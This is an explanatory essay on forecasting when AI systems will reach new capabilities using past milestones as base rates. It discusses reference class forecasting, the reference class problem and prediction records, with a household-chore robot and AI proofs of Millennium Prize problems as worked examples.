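# Using past AI milestones as base rates for forecasting new AI capabilities

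## What it means to forecast an AI capability from past milestones

Forecasting an AI capability from past milestones means estimating when machines will first manage a task, based on when they first managed other tasks and how those dates compared with what people had expected. A milestone is a dated AI achievement that anyone can check against a stated criterion. The target is the new capability being forecast. People use this method because the dates of past achievements are on record, but nobody has a dependable theory of how quickly research produces a given ability.

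Suppose the target is a robot that does ordinary housework, unaided, in a home it has never seen. The robot maker Figure got part of the way there in September 2026, when it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its humanoids to work in them without any new training. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote on X that the question was whether a humanoid can enter an unfamiliar home and get to work on its own. The jobs were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole job. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of the trials, against 9% for a model that had not learned from Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Another company, in San Francisco, is betting that humanoids can already work as a cleaning service. *Can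 a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) notes that earlier automation struggled in the kind of clutter they would face. None of this meets the target yet, because a robot that fails at nearly half of a short list of chores still needs a person standing by.

Suppose, hypothetically, that roboticists expect a new capability in ten years, which from the end of 2026 means the end of 2036. A forecaster who thinks of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, years before many specialists had expected it, will want to shorten that wait. A forecaster who thinks of self-driving cars, which came years after their developers had promised them, will want to lengthen it. Halving the wait gives 2031 and doubling it gives 2046, a fifteen-year difference that comes from the choice of milestone rather than from any evidence about robots.

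A forecaster who argues by analogy claims that one past milestone resembles the target closely enough to inform its date. A base rate requires more cases. It is how often, or how soon, something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If a forecaster collects twelve milestones and finds that eight came later than a particular published forecast predicted, the base rate of lateness in that class is eight in twelve. Calling a milestone "early" or "late" requires comparing it with a named and dated forecast or a measured trend, because the same achievement can be early by one forecast and late by another.

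### The outside view

The idea that forecasters should start with the class of similar cases rather than the individual case goes back to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977). In *Intuitive Prediction*, they separated what one knows about the case at hand (for a new novel, its author, style and plot) from what one knows about how similar cases turned out (how novels sell). They found that people rely on even scant knowledge of the case and neglect what they know about similar ones.

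Plans often run late because many things can go wrong, even if each is unlikely. A building, for example, opens on time only if no delivery is delayed, no one strikes and the weather is good. With ten independent hazards at 5% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, which few people would guess from reading the list. Forecasting by thinking through the parts of a particular project is now known as the inside view. The outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases, such as how long similar buildings usually take, without any model of how this one will unfold.

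*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a good example from Kahneman's own experience. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that it would need 18 to 30 months. When asked how comparable teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. The expert had known how the other teams fared but had still made an optimistic guess along with everyone else.

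Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a routine called reference class forecasting. It has three steps:

1. Identify a class of past, similar projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

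Roads in Hong Kong show the arithmetic. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, gathered records of 25 completed projects and computed each one's overrun, meaning the extra time it took as a share of the time planned. To find how much to add to a new schedule, they looked for the smallest overrun that a chosen share p of the past projects had stayed within:

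Q(p) = min{x : Pr(X ≤ x) ≥ p}

where X is the overrun of a past project. For schedules drawn up at an early stage, Q came to 26% at p = 0.5 and 75% at p = 0.8. A road that its engineers expect to finish in four years therefore gets about five years if the planner accepts even odds of running over, and seven if the planner wants to be 80% sure.

They also checked the method on cost estimates by leaving out one project at a time and computing the allowance from the others. The 80% allowance would have covered 14 of 18 projects and the 50% allowance 9 of 18, about as close to the intended rates as 18 projects allow. Applying this result to the next road means assuming it will be like these 18, which all came from the same agency and roughly the same period.

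Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw away what they know about the case. Their own procedure has a correction for combining it with the record:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive guess − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past guesses of this sort and what then happened. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and ρ is about 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 8,800. If the editor's past guesses had been uncorrelated with sales (ρ = 0), the corrected estimate would be 4,000 for every book of that type. The formula is standard statistics, but Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically evaluated the procedure around it. For AI, ρ is hard to estimate because few people have a long enough record of guesses.

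### One event, many classes

The Hong Kong figures also show that one project can belong to several classes, each with its own rate, and that all of those rates can be correct. In the Hong Kong class, 8 in 10 projects finished late, and the average overrun on early schedules was 58%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared them with 863 road projects from 34 countries, of which 6 in 10 finished late, with an average overrun of 38% across all 863. A new road in Hong Kong belongs to both classes. It may also belong to the class of roads with tunnels, or of roads built by a contractor with a bad reputation.

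Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn discussed it in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known advice on it in 1949: use the narrowest class for which you have reliable statistics. That works reasonably well for the Hong Kong case, since the local roads are a narrower class with usable numbers, but not for the housework robot. The robot belongs both with skills that machines learned quickly once they had enough data and with machines that have to act safely among people and furniture. Neither class contains the other, and their overlap, which would be the most useful class, has almost no finished cases. On the usual reading of Reichenbach, one may then infer nothing. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* disputes this and argues that a reasonable, informative conclusion is often still available. In practice, forecasters have to accept that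 view if they are to keep forecasting.

The problem affects people who define probability as a frequency, but Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that versions of it also arise under the other main interpretations, including the one that treats a probability as a personal degree of belief. Counting more milestones does not help much. To prefer one class, a forecaster needs a reason to think that the feature its members share, such as having to work in the physical world, made them slow, and that reason has to come from knowledge of the cases. People with identical lists of dates can therefore still disagree about which dates to use.

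*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) observes that AI forecasters who take the outside view rarely justify their grouping of cases beyond saying that the cases seem alike. One example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who noted that transistor counts, disk sizes and network capacity had all grown exponentially, put AI in the same category and concluded that it would grow that way too. His argument depends on whether AI belongs in that category.

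### How AI milestones differ from buildings

A forecaster who wants past AI milestones with a clear criterion, a firm date and an earlier forecast to compare them with will often find only a handful. That is a small reference class. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a Canadian hydroelectric project, puts the usual minimum at 20 to 30 past projects and adds that more is better.

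Past AI milestones differ from one another much more than motorways do. Motorways vary in length and terrain, but a Go match and a driverless taxi ride have hardly anything in common. Kahneman and Tversky called some forecasting problems "essentially unique", such as predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia, and thought that experts there had only the particulars of the case to go on. Flyvbjerg likewise concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies.

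Kahneman and Tversky offered a partial solution, which is to compare a different quantity. Development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but much easier to compare by percentage overrun, because an overrun mostly reflects how realistic the planners were. The counterpart for AI is the forecast ratio: the actual wait for a milestone divided by the forecast wait. A ratio below 1 means the milestone came early, and above 1 means it came late. The Hong Kong road that took seven years instead of four has a ratio of 1.75, and one can compare that with the ratio for a game or an exam, even though the tasks differ, because the ratio measures forecasters' error. But the ratio doesn't show whether the people who forecast Go erred for the same reasons as the people who now forecast housework.

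Ratios also need care with unfinished cases, which are milestones that nobody has reached yet and for which only a minimum wait is known. Leaving them out can make the record look better than it is, as would have happened if the curriculum expert had counted only the teams that finished and ignored the colleagues who gave up.

The last difference weakens the statistics most. A strike on one building site seldom delays a site in another country, but AI milestones share causes, such as cheaper computing, bigger datasets, training methods that spread from one field to others, and surges of investment. When several milestones arrive early together, they may all reflect the same surprise. If the errors in ten forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is about as informative as the average of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent cases. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but ten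 milestones may well provide about as much information as two independent ones.

A long-standing objection to the outside view is that it cannot predict anything unprecedented, and Flyvbjerg concedes this. Kahneman and Tversky reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional. Their reply is fair for forecasts about books and roads but weaker for AI, where the pace of progress may be changing. This is one reason to check any base rate against current measurements.

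### The record of AI predictions

Expert prediction is an alternative to forecasting from milestones, and *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to check its record. It covers 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. The years varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Some 34 of the 95 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their predicted waits were much like those of the rest. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that allowed a test fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy, so the data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they die.

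Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions were no better than amateurs' or at least could not be told apart from them, came from a mistake. AI Impacts explained in 2016, in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, that they had misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it recorded whether each person was an expert, but it recorded how each prediction was justified, and several people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. When Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation, the groups did differ. Researchers working specifically on general AI put its arrival 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

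Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and listed the points it did not affect: the experts' wide disagreement, the many failed predictions, and the psychological research suggesting that expertise is hard to acquire in this domain. The evidence for the twenty-year habit is weaker. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still report it but caution that the dataset is limited. The dataset also draws heavily on a few groups. Luke Muehlhauser, who went back to many of the original texts in 2016, found that about 70% of a closely related collection of forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

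Weather forecasters judge their own uncertainty well because they learn the next day whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI learns nothing until it arrives or the predicted date passes, which may take decades. But people also predicted when AI would reach narrower milestones, such as winning at Go, that have already happened, so we can measure the errors in those forecasts. Muehlhauser asked whether forecasters should correct today's views for the patterns in earlier predictions, and suggested also collecting old long-range forecasts of other technologies, such as self-driving cars. Ten years later, Sarma and colleagues still count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

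In order, the method goes like this:

1. Define the target by writing resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether and when the robot has done the housework.
2. Choose the past milestones by a rule that does not depend on how early or late they came, and keep the unfinished cases in.
3. Measure how early or late each milestone came against a named, dated forecast, and write the result as a forecast ratio.
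4. Judge how closely each milestone resembles the target in the features that plausibly governed its timing.
5. Compute from the ratios a probability that the target arrives by a given year, with an allowance for how few and how entangled the cases are.
6. Check that probability against trend extrapolation, which extends a measured series, such as the share of household trials that robots complete, to the date at which it crosses the required threshold.

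## Defining the capability and dating past milestones the same way

Before comparing the housework robot with past milestones, a forecaster has to decide which moment in a capability's history counts as its arrival. There are at least five candidates:

- First demonstration: a machine does the task once, usually in conditions its makers chose.
- Human-level performance: it does the task as well as a competent person.
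- Reliable performance: it succeeds so regularly that nobody has to stand by.
- Wide use: a large share of the people who could use it do.
- Official recognition: a body with authority in the matter, such as a regulator or a prize committee, declares the thing done.

Suppose two capabilities were both first demonstrated in 2010 and both came into wide use in 2025. A forecaster who dates one by its first demonstration and the other by its wide use will find a fifteen-year lag, and may look for a cause even though the lag comes only from dating them differently.

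Comparisons between mathematics and driving can easily go wrong when people date the two milestones by different standards. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) recounts that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. People date that milestone by its first demonstration, but they judge driverless cars by wide use, calling them slow to arrive because so few passengers ride in them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) estimated that driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, so their first demonstration had already happened. If we instead dated driving by first demonstration and mathematics by official recognition, driverless cars would have arrived by 2024, while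 AI would not yet have solved any of mathematics' great prize problems.

The five dates are also closer together for some capabilities than for others. A proof has to be found only once, so little further reliability is needed after a correct first demonstration. A robot that folds towels has to do it repeatedly and in different kitchens, so its first demonstration can come well before it is reliable.

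### The Millennium Prize rules

Official recognition can trail far behind the achievement, and the Riemann hypothesis is a good example. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offers $1 million. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution goes through these stages:

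1. A qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, publishes it. The institute accepts no direct submissions.
2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians examine it.
3. It gains general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute judges this from the papers, conferences and awards that deal with the solution.
4. The institute decides whether the solution merits detailed consideration. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, and then decides whether to pay.

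An award by the end of 2027 therefore requires publication by the end of 2025, so an AI that solved all six remaining problems in early 2026 would be too late to receive one by then.

FRI asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2027. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he cut his probability to 2% after finding the two-year wait after publication in the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules. Keeping the probability slightly above zero was reasonable, because the institute can change its rules at any time. A prediction market on the wallet app Solflare, *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, gave an award before 2028 a 13% chance, although the solution would also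 have to be published by the end of 2025.

AI then solved two of the problems within eleven weeks. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". The Riemann proof followed in November.

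The Clay Mathematics Institute published its statement on the Riemann proof, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), on 4 December. The institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and expected the road to rigorous human understanding to be arduous. It acknowledged that its rules date from a time when computer checking of proofs was far less developed, but it stood by their underlying principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", of which a computer check can supply only the first. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that the proof, 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, had passed independent verification by 25 November but still lacked a complete explanation for human readers.

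Even if a journal had published each proof on the day it was announced, the earliest possible awards would be in September and November 2028. The Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, took longer. Mayland puts the gap between publication and award at seven years, and a similar gap would delay awards for the new proofs until 2033 or later. The institute may also never award a prize, since the rules let it withhold one if it cannot settle who deserves the credit. A forecaster who dates mathematical milestones by official recognition could therefore permanently count a solved problem as unsolved.

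### How wording moves a date

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether smooth fluid motion always stays smooth, and the institute poses it in four versions. As The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains, OpenAI's system established the two versions that amount to a disproof. The prize rules allow for an answer in either direction, but the Solflare market's rules count only a positive proof. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question that opened in 2024, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, requires an AI working independently and a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. The same piece of mathematics therefore gets a different date under each wording:

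| What has to happen | Date for the Navier–Stokes proof |
|---|---|
| An AI produces a proof, with a version in Lean | September 2026 |
| A journal publishes it, and the AI worked independently (Metaculus) | The day of publication, if the AI's work counts as independent |
| The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize | September 2028 at the earliest |
| The institute awards the prize for a positive proof (Solflare) | Never |

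AI may have reached a milestone but not a version of it with one extra condition. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 after playing far more games against itself than anyone could play in a lifetime. The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers include a stricter task, beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. AlphaGo's victory did not meet that condition, so 2016 is the wrong date for the stricter task.

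The definition also matters for self-driving cars, which the engineering body SAE International grades by level. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set limits, such as one city in fair weather, while a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can. Driverless taxis have reached Level 4, but no car has reached Level 5. Mayland, who also forecast the spread of Level 4 taxis, first checked how stable SAE's definition had been, because a change in it could alter the answer even if the cars stayed the same.

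The wording of a milestone affects forecasts as well as outcomes. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another group the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same world. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. One of their guesses is that people asked about occupations pictured widespread use, even though they were told to consider only feasibility.

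The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Researchers who were asked for the year by which the tasks milestone had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away. Others were asked for probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. If the milestone arrives after 17 years, its forecast ratio will be 1 using the first group's answers and 0.5 using the second group's, so it will look either on time or very early.

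Grace and colleagues counted each task in the survey as feasible once a leading lab could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any lab chose to. This can happen before the first demonstration, so a forecaster who checks the survey against demonstration dates will place AI capabilities somewhat too late.

### When to start the clock

Measuring a wait also requires a starting date. Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles record in *The Millennium Prize Problems* that the Clay Mathematics Institute announced its list on 24 May 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, or one in 25 years counting from the announcement. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the list, about a century on average, which makes it one in a hundred years. Both rates fit the record, but they give different forecasts.

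Seven problems open for 25 years make about 175 problem-years, and one solution in that time is a rate of 0.57% per problem per year. Over a century the total is about 700 problem-years and the rate 0.14%. If the rate r stays constant, the chance that somebody solves at least one of the six remaining problems in the next ten years is

P = 1 − e^(−6 × 10 × r)

which comes to 29% with the clock starting in 2000 and 8% with the clock starting a century back.

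The 25-year count is fairer. The institute chose problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so the earlier years could not include a success. Fermat's Last Theorem was older than any problem on the list, but it was not a candidate because Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s. Counting the earlier decades adds years of failure but leaves out the old problems that mathematicians solved during those decades. Even so, both rates come from a period when humans did the work, and nobody would have expected two solutions in one autumn from either rate.

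For a single problem, the possible start dates can vary even more. Mayland dates the Navier–Stokes equations to 1822, which makes the wait 204 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the question about smooth motion is roughly 90 years old. Counting from the creation of the prize gives 26 years. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI set its system to work on the six remaining problems on 1 September, a week before it released the proof.

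The starting date for robot housework is equally uncertain. According to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, Quasar Industries of NewJersey promoted a household robot called Klatu in the 1970s that could not do even half of what the company promised. People have waited half a century if we count from Klatu, but a few years if we count from the first robots that learned chores from large datasets.

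The forecast ratio avoids most of this trouble, because the actual wait and the forecast wait both begin on the day of the forecast. If somebody said in 2016 that a problem would take twenty years and an AI solved it in 2026, the ratio is 0.5, however old the problem was.

### Criteria for the housework robot

For the housework robot, the date that matters to a household is reliable performance, and resolution criteria for it could run as follows:

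1. Homes: an independent tester draws 50 lived-in homes at random from volunteers. Neither the robot nor its maker has visited, mapped or collected data in any of them, and nobody tidies up or moves furniture for the test. The robot runs the same software in every home.
2. Tasks: each home has eight chores. The robot tidies the living room, makes a bed, folds a load of laundry and puts it away, loads and starts the dishwasher, wipes the kitchen surfaces, vacuums the floors, cleans the bathroom and takes out the rubbish. A resident explains the chores once, as to a new cleaner, and the robot has eight hours.
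3. Failure rate: a chore counts only if the robot finishes all of it to a written standard. It may fail at most 20 of the 400 chores, or 5%. Any injury, or any damage costing more than $100, fails the whole test.
4. No remote help: after the explanation, nobody steers, prompts or resets the robot, in the home or from a distance. If a person steps in, even for safety, the chore is a failure.
5. Date: the tester registers the test in advance and publishes every result. The target's date is the last day of the first test that a robot passes.

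The 5% failure rate is a compromise. If failures are independent, a robot that succeeds at 95% of chores finishes all eight in 66% of homes (0.95⁸). That is useful, but it might not be reliable enough for a paid cleaner. The time limit is generous so that slow robots can pass.

The safety rule doesn't rule out fairly frequent accidents. Even if no accident occurs in 400 chores, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 400 at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot doing eight chores a day would have an accident about every seventeen days. Showing that accidents are much rarer than that would take thousands of chores, so passing this test would be evidence of competence more than of safety.

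Registering tests in advance matters because a company that ran many small trials and publicised the best one could pass by luck. If the forecast is about reliable performance, past milestones should also be dated from when performance became reliable. For a driverless taxi, that date is the start of regular service without a safety driver rather than the first trip around a test track.

### What household robots can do in late 2026

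Figure's September trial in 30 rented homes comes closest to meeting these criteria. 爱范儿 reports 237 successes in 420 trials, the 56% success rate, and says the evaluation was blind. The margin of error would be about five percentage points either way if the trials were independent, but it is probably wider because each home supplied about 14 trials and one difficult bedroom could cause several failures.

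The rules were strict in some ways. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技, reports that a robot tidying a living room had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and that a single safety intervention by a person meant failure. Figure also tested with toys, towels and bedding that were not in the data it used to teach the chores.

But the robots had learned these three chores elsewhere, so the trial measured whether known skills carry over to new homes, not whether a robot can take on whatever a household needs. Figure also ran the test itself and arranged the objects beforehand. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes company videos in which a person handed over the basket for the toys. Tidying the room took about a minute and a half, and folding four towels took more than five minutes. A robot that succeeded 56% of the time at each of the eight chores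 in the criteria would finish the whole list in about one home in a hundred.

The robots on sale show why the criteria need a clause about remote help. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, offers its humanoid NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo oękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, wrote in July that NEO was due in American homes at the end of the year and that operators would steer it at first. In October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра still described it as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). The kitchen might end up clean either way, but a forecaster who counted an operator's work as meeting the target would be dating remote-controlled housework rather than a robot's ability to do housework on its own.

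Simulated kitchens allow tests of more chores, but they leave out real dishes and real water. On RoboCasa365, a benchmark of 50 household tasks, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports an average success rate of 57.4%, 10.8 points above the previous best. Success varies widely by task. The model in *ZimaBlue* (2026) closed the fridge in 96% of attempts and loaded the dishwasher in 54%, but it prepared coffee in 22% and packed identical lunches in 6%. Longer chores give a robot more chances to fail. If a robot completes each step 78% of the time, about the *ZimaBlue* model's average on the simplest tasks, it completes five independent steps in a row only 29% of the time.

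No robot in these reports comes near the 5% failure limit across eight chores, so the limit can stay at 5%. Once a robot meets it, the limit could drop to 1%. A robot failing at that rate would finish all eight chores in 92% of homes.

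## Choosing which past milestones go on the list

After writing the target's criteria, a forecaster needs past cases to compare the target with. Even good forecasters may try one comparison after another without first making a list, giving each as much weight as seems reasonable. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who noticed the two-year wait in the Millennium Prize rules, worked roughly this way on the two questions he discussed with FRI.

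### How Mayland chose his comparisons

One question was what share of American ride-hailing trips Level 4 driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. Mayland started from FRI's estimate of 0.27% for the end of 2024. He noticed that the estimate covered only Waymo, a robotaxi company that publishes its figures fairly openly. Tesla, Uber and Lyft might be less open, which would make the question harder to settle.

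He then looked at how fast other technologies had spread. Adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off, and he judged that driverless taxis were near the bottom of the steep part. Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis suggested that trips were doubling every year. His median forecasts were therefore 2.2% for 2027 (0.27% doubled three times) and 17.3% for 2030 (0.27% doubled six times).

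Mayland also did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had turned out wrong and asking why. It might be too low if regulators were lenient and Tesla turned its existing cars into robotaxis all at once. It might be too high if an accident set off a backlash, since a single year without growth would halve his 2030 figure. The panel's experts forecast a share for 2027 more than three times his, and he suspected that they were linking self-driving cars too closely to AI in general. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies face new regulations in each city.

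Mayland's comparisons were other technologies and the recent growth of the same technology, not AI milestones. That makes sense for a question about adoption, but it would help less with the housework robot, because an adoption curve begins only after the technology exists.

The other question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The problems' long history suggested slow progress. When the interviewer asked whether AI's scores on mathematical benchmarks were a useful reference class, Mayland said he didn't know. He thought the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems written by experts, was a little closer to a Millennium problem than the International Mathematical Olympiad was. But a Millennium problem takes deep thought over a very long time, so he found it hard to conclude much from either.

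He also distrusted his own sense of what is hard. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines can excel at things people find difficult, such as complex calculation, and do badly at things people find trivial, such as moving objects around. A problem that has defeated mathematicians for a century might therefore be easier for a machine than it looks, while people may expect too much of a housework robot because they find it easy to make a bed.

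A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast most. Hassabis said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and he gave the remark a good deal of weight. His probabilities were 2% for 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The 2030 figure was about twice the panel's median.

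Hassabis was nearly right about the date but had the wrong company. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, about two months after the year and a half he had predicted. Mayland's forecast is still open, because he counts the problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says it is. An insider's remark was a better guide here than a century of mathematical history. That doesn't mean forecasters should generally trust executives, and other panel members had good reasons not to.

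### What fast and slow forecasters cite

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words that members of FRI's panel (LEAP) wrote to explain their forecasts. Panel members who disagreed about the future often cited different past events.

People who expected fast progress on FrontierMath pointed to older benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems on which AI scores had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. A sceptic replied that the designers of many older benchmarks had chosen problems just within AI's reach, while FrontierMath's designers had aimed for the limits of human ability. On driverless taxis, one side cited Waymo's growth and the other cited a long history of overpromising.

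Forecasters who expected fast progress on the Millennium problems cited Hassabis and AI's gold medals at the Olympiad. Most of them either did not discuss base rates or argued that AI had made past rates a poor guide. Many of those who expected slow progress stressed how few of the problems anyone had solved. One quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI's proof, that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on these problems.

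Agreeing on the cases would not have settled the panellists' disagreement. One saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another, looking at almost the same period, called its progress "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems.

Profession didn't explain the disagreement either. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, not much more than chance would produce. So a forecaster can't settle which past cases matter by asking a particular profession.

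### Selection on surprise

People remember AlphaGo because it came early and self-driving cars because they came late, but they rarely talk about milestones that arrived when experts expected. A list drawn from memory will therefore contain too many early and late arrivals, even if every date on it is correct.

Take an invented population of 20 milestones. Three arrived in half the forecast time or less, three took at least twice the forecast time, and the other 14 fell in between. Now suppose that a forecaster remembers all six extreme cases but only two of the ordinary ones:

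| Forecast ratio | All 20 milestones | The 8 remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 3 (15%) | 3 (38%) |
| Between 0.5 and 2 | 14 (70%) | 2 (25%) |
| 2 or more | 3 (15%) | 3 (38%) |

If roboticists expect the housework robot in ten years, the full population of milestones implies a 15% chance that it arrives within five years and a 15% chance that it takes at least twenty. The remembered list implies a 38% chance of each. Both distributions are centered near ten years, so a forecaster who checks only the average won't notice anything wrong with the remembered list.

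Uneven recall can skew the list too. If the forecaster also forgets two of the three very late milestones, perhaps because nobody ever achieved them, six remain, of which three came very early and only one came very late.

A standard statistical correction for this kind of problem is to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of getting onto the list. In this example, people remember one ordinary milestone in seven, so each of the two on the list should count as seven, which brings their total back to 14. But nobody knows the real rates at which people remember AI milestones. Adding more remembered cases doesn't help, because people's memory selects those cases in the same way.

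### Reference class tennis

Choosing cases deliberately creates a different problem, which forecasters call reference class tennis. Each side picks the class that supports the answer it already had, and there is nobody to decide between them. For example, an optimist about housework robots might compare them to image recognition and translation, which improved quickly, while a pessimist compares them to self-driving cars. The optimist then cites warehouse robots, and the pessimist cites fifty years of failed household robots.

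David Manheim, another superforecaster, argued in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020) that no choice of reference class is neutral, because each depends on a model of how the world works. He tried to forecast Tesla's share price six months ahead. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year but was by then $1,800, so its own history was a bad guide. Using all shares or all carmakers as the reference class seemed worse. He ended up using option prices, which show how much investors expect a share price to move.

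Manheim guessed that the economist Robin Hanson would forecast the impact of AI using a reference class of supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, might use a sped-up version of the evolution of intelligence. Manheim advised consulting many reference classes instead of defending one.

His readers mostly agreed but said the hard part was deciding how much weight to give each class. Some classes fit badly, and others overlap so much that using both counts the same evidence twice. One reader pointed out that N shares can form 2ᴺ classes, even before anyone chooses a time period, so the few that come to mind are a biased sample. Another offered $100 for a solution.

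Manheim replied that weights were better than nothing but that a causal model would help more. If share prices move like a random walk, for example, a forecaster needs to look up how much they fluctuate, and the choice of comparison shares matters much less. The same seems true of AI milestones, although people understand share prices much better than they understand what produces a new capability.

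Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has worked at OpenAI, wanted people to drop the term "outside view". He had heard them use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He estimated that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. He thought the good reputation of reference classes was leading people to put undeserved trust in the other methods. He asked people to name the specific method they were using, whether reference class forecasting, trend extrapolation, analogy, deference or intuition.

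Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting". Under the test he proposed, a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the target differs from the examples more than the examples differ from one another. Comparing a housework robot with chess, Go and poker fails that test. But adding driving, translation and protein folding makes the examples so different from one another that almost any target would pass, so a forecaster can pass the test just by choosing more varied milestones.

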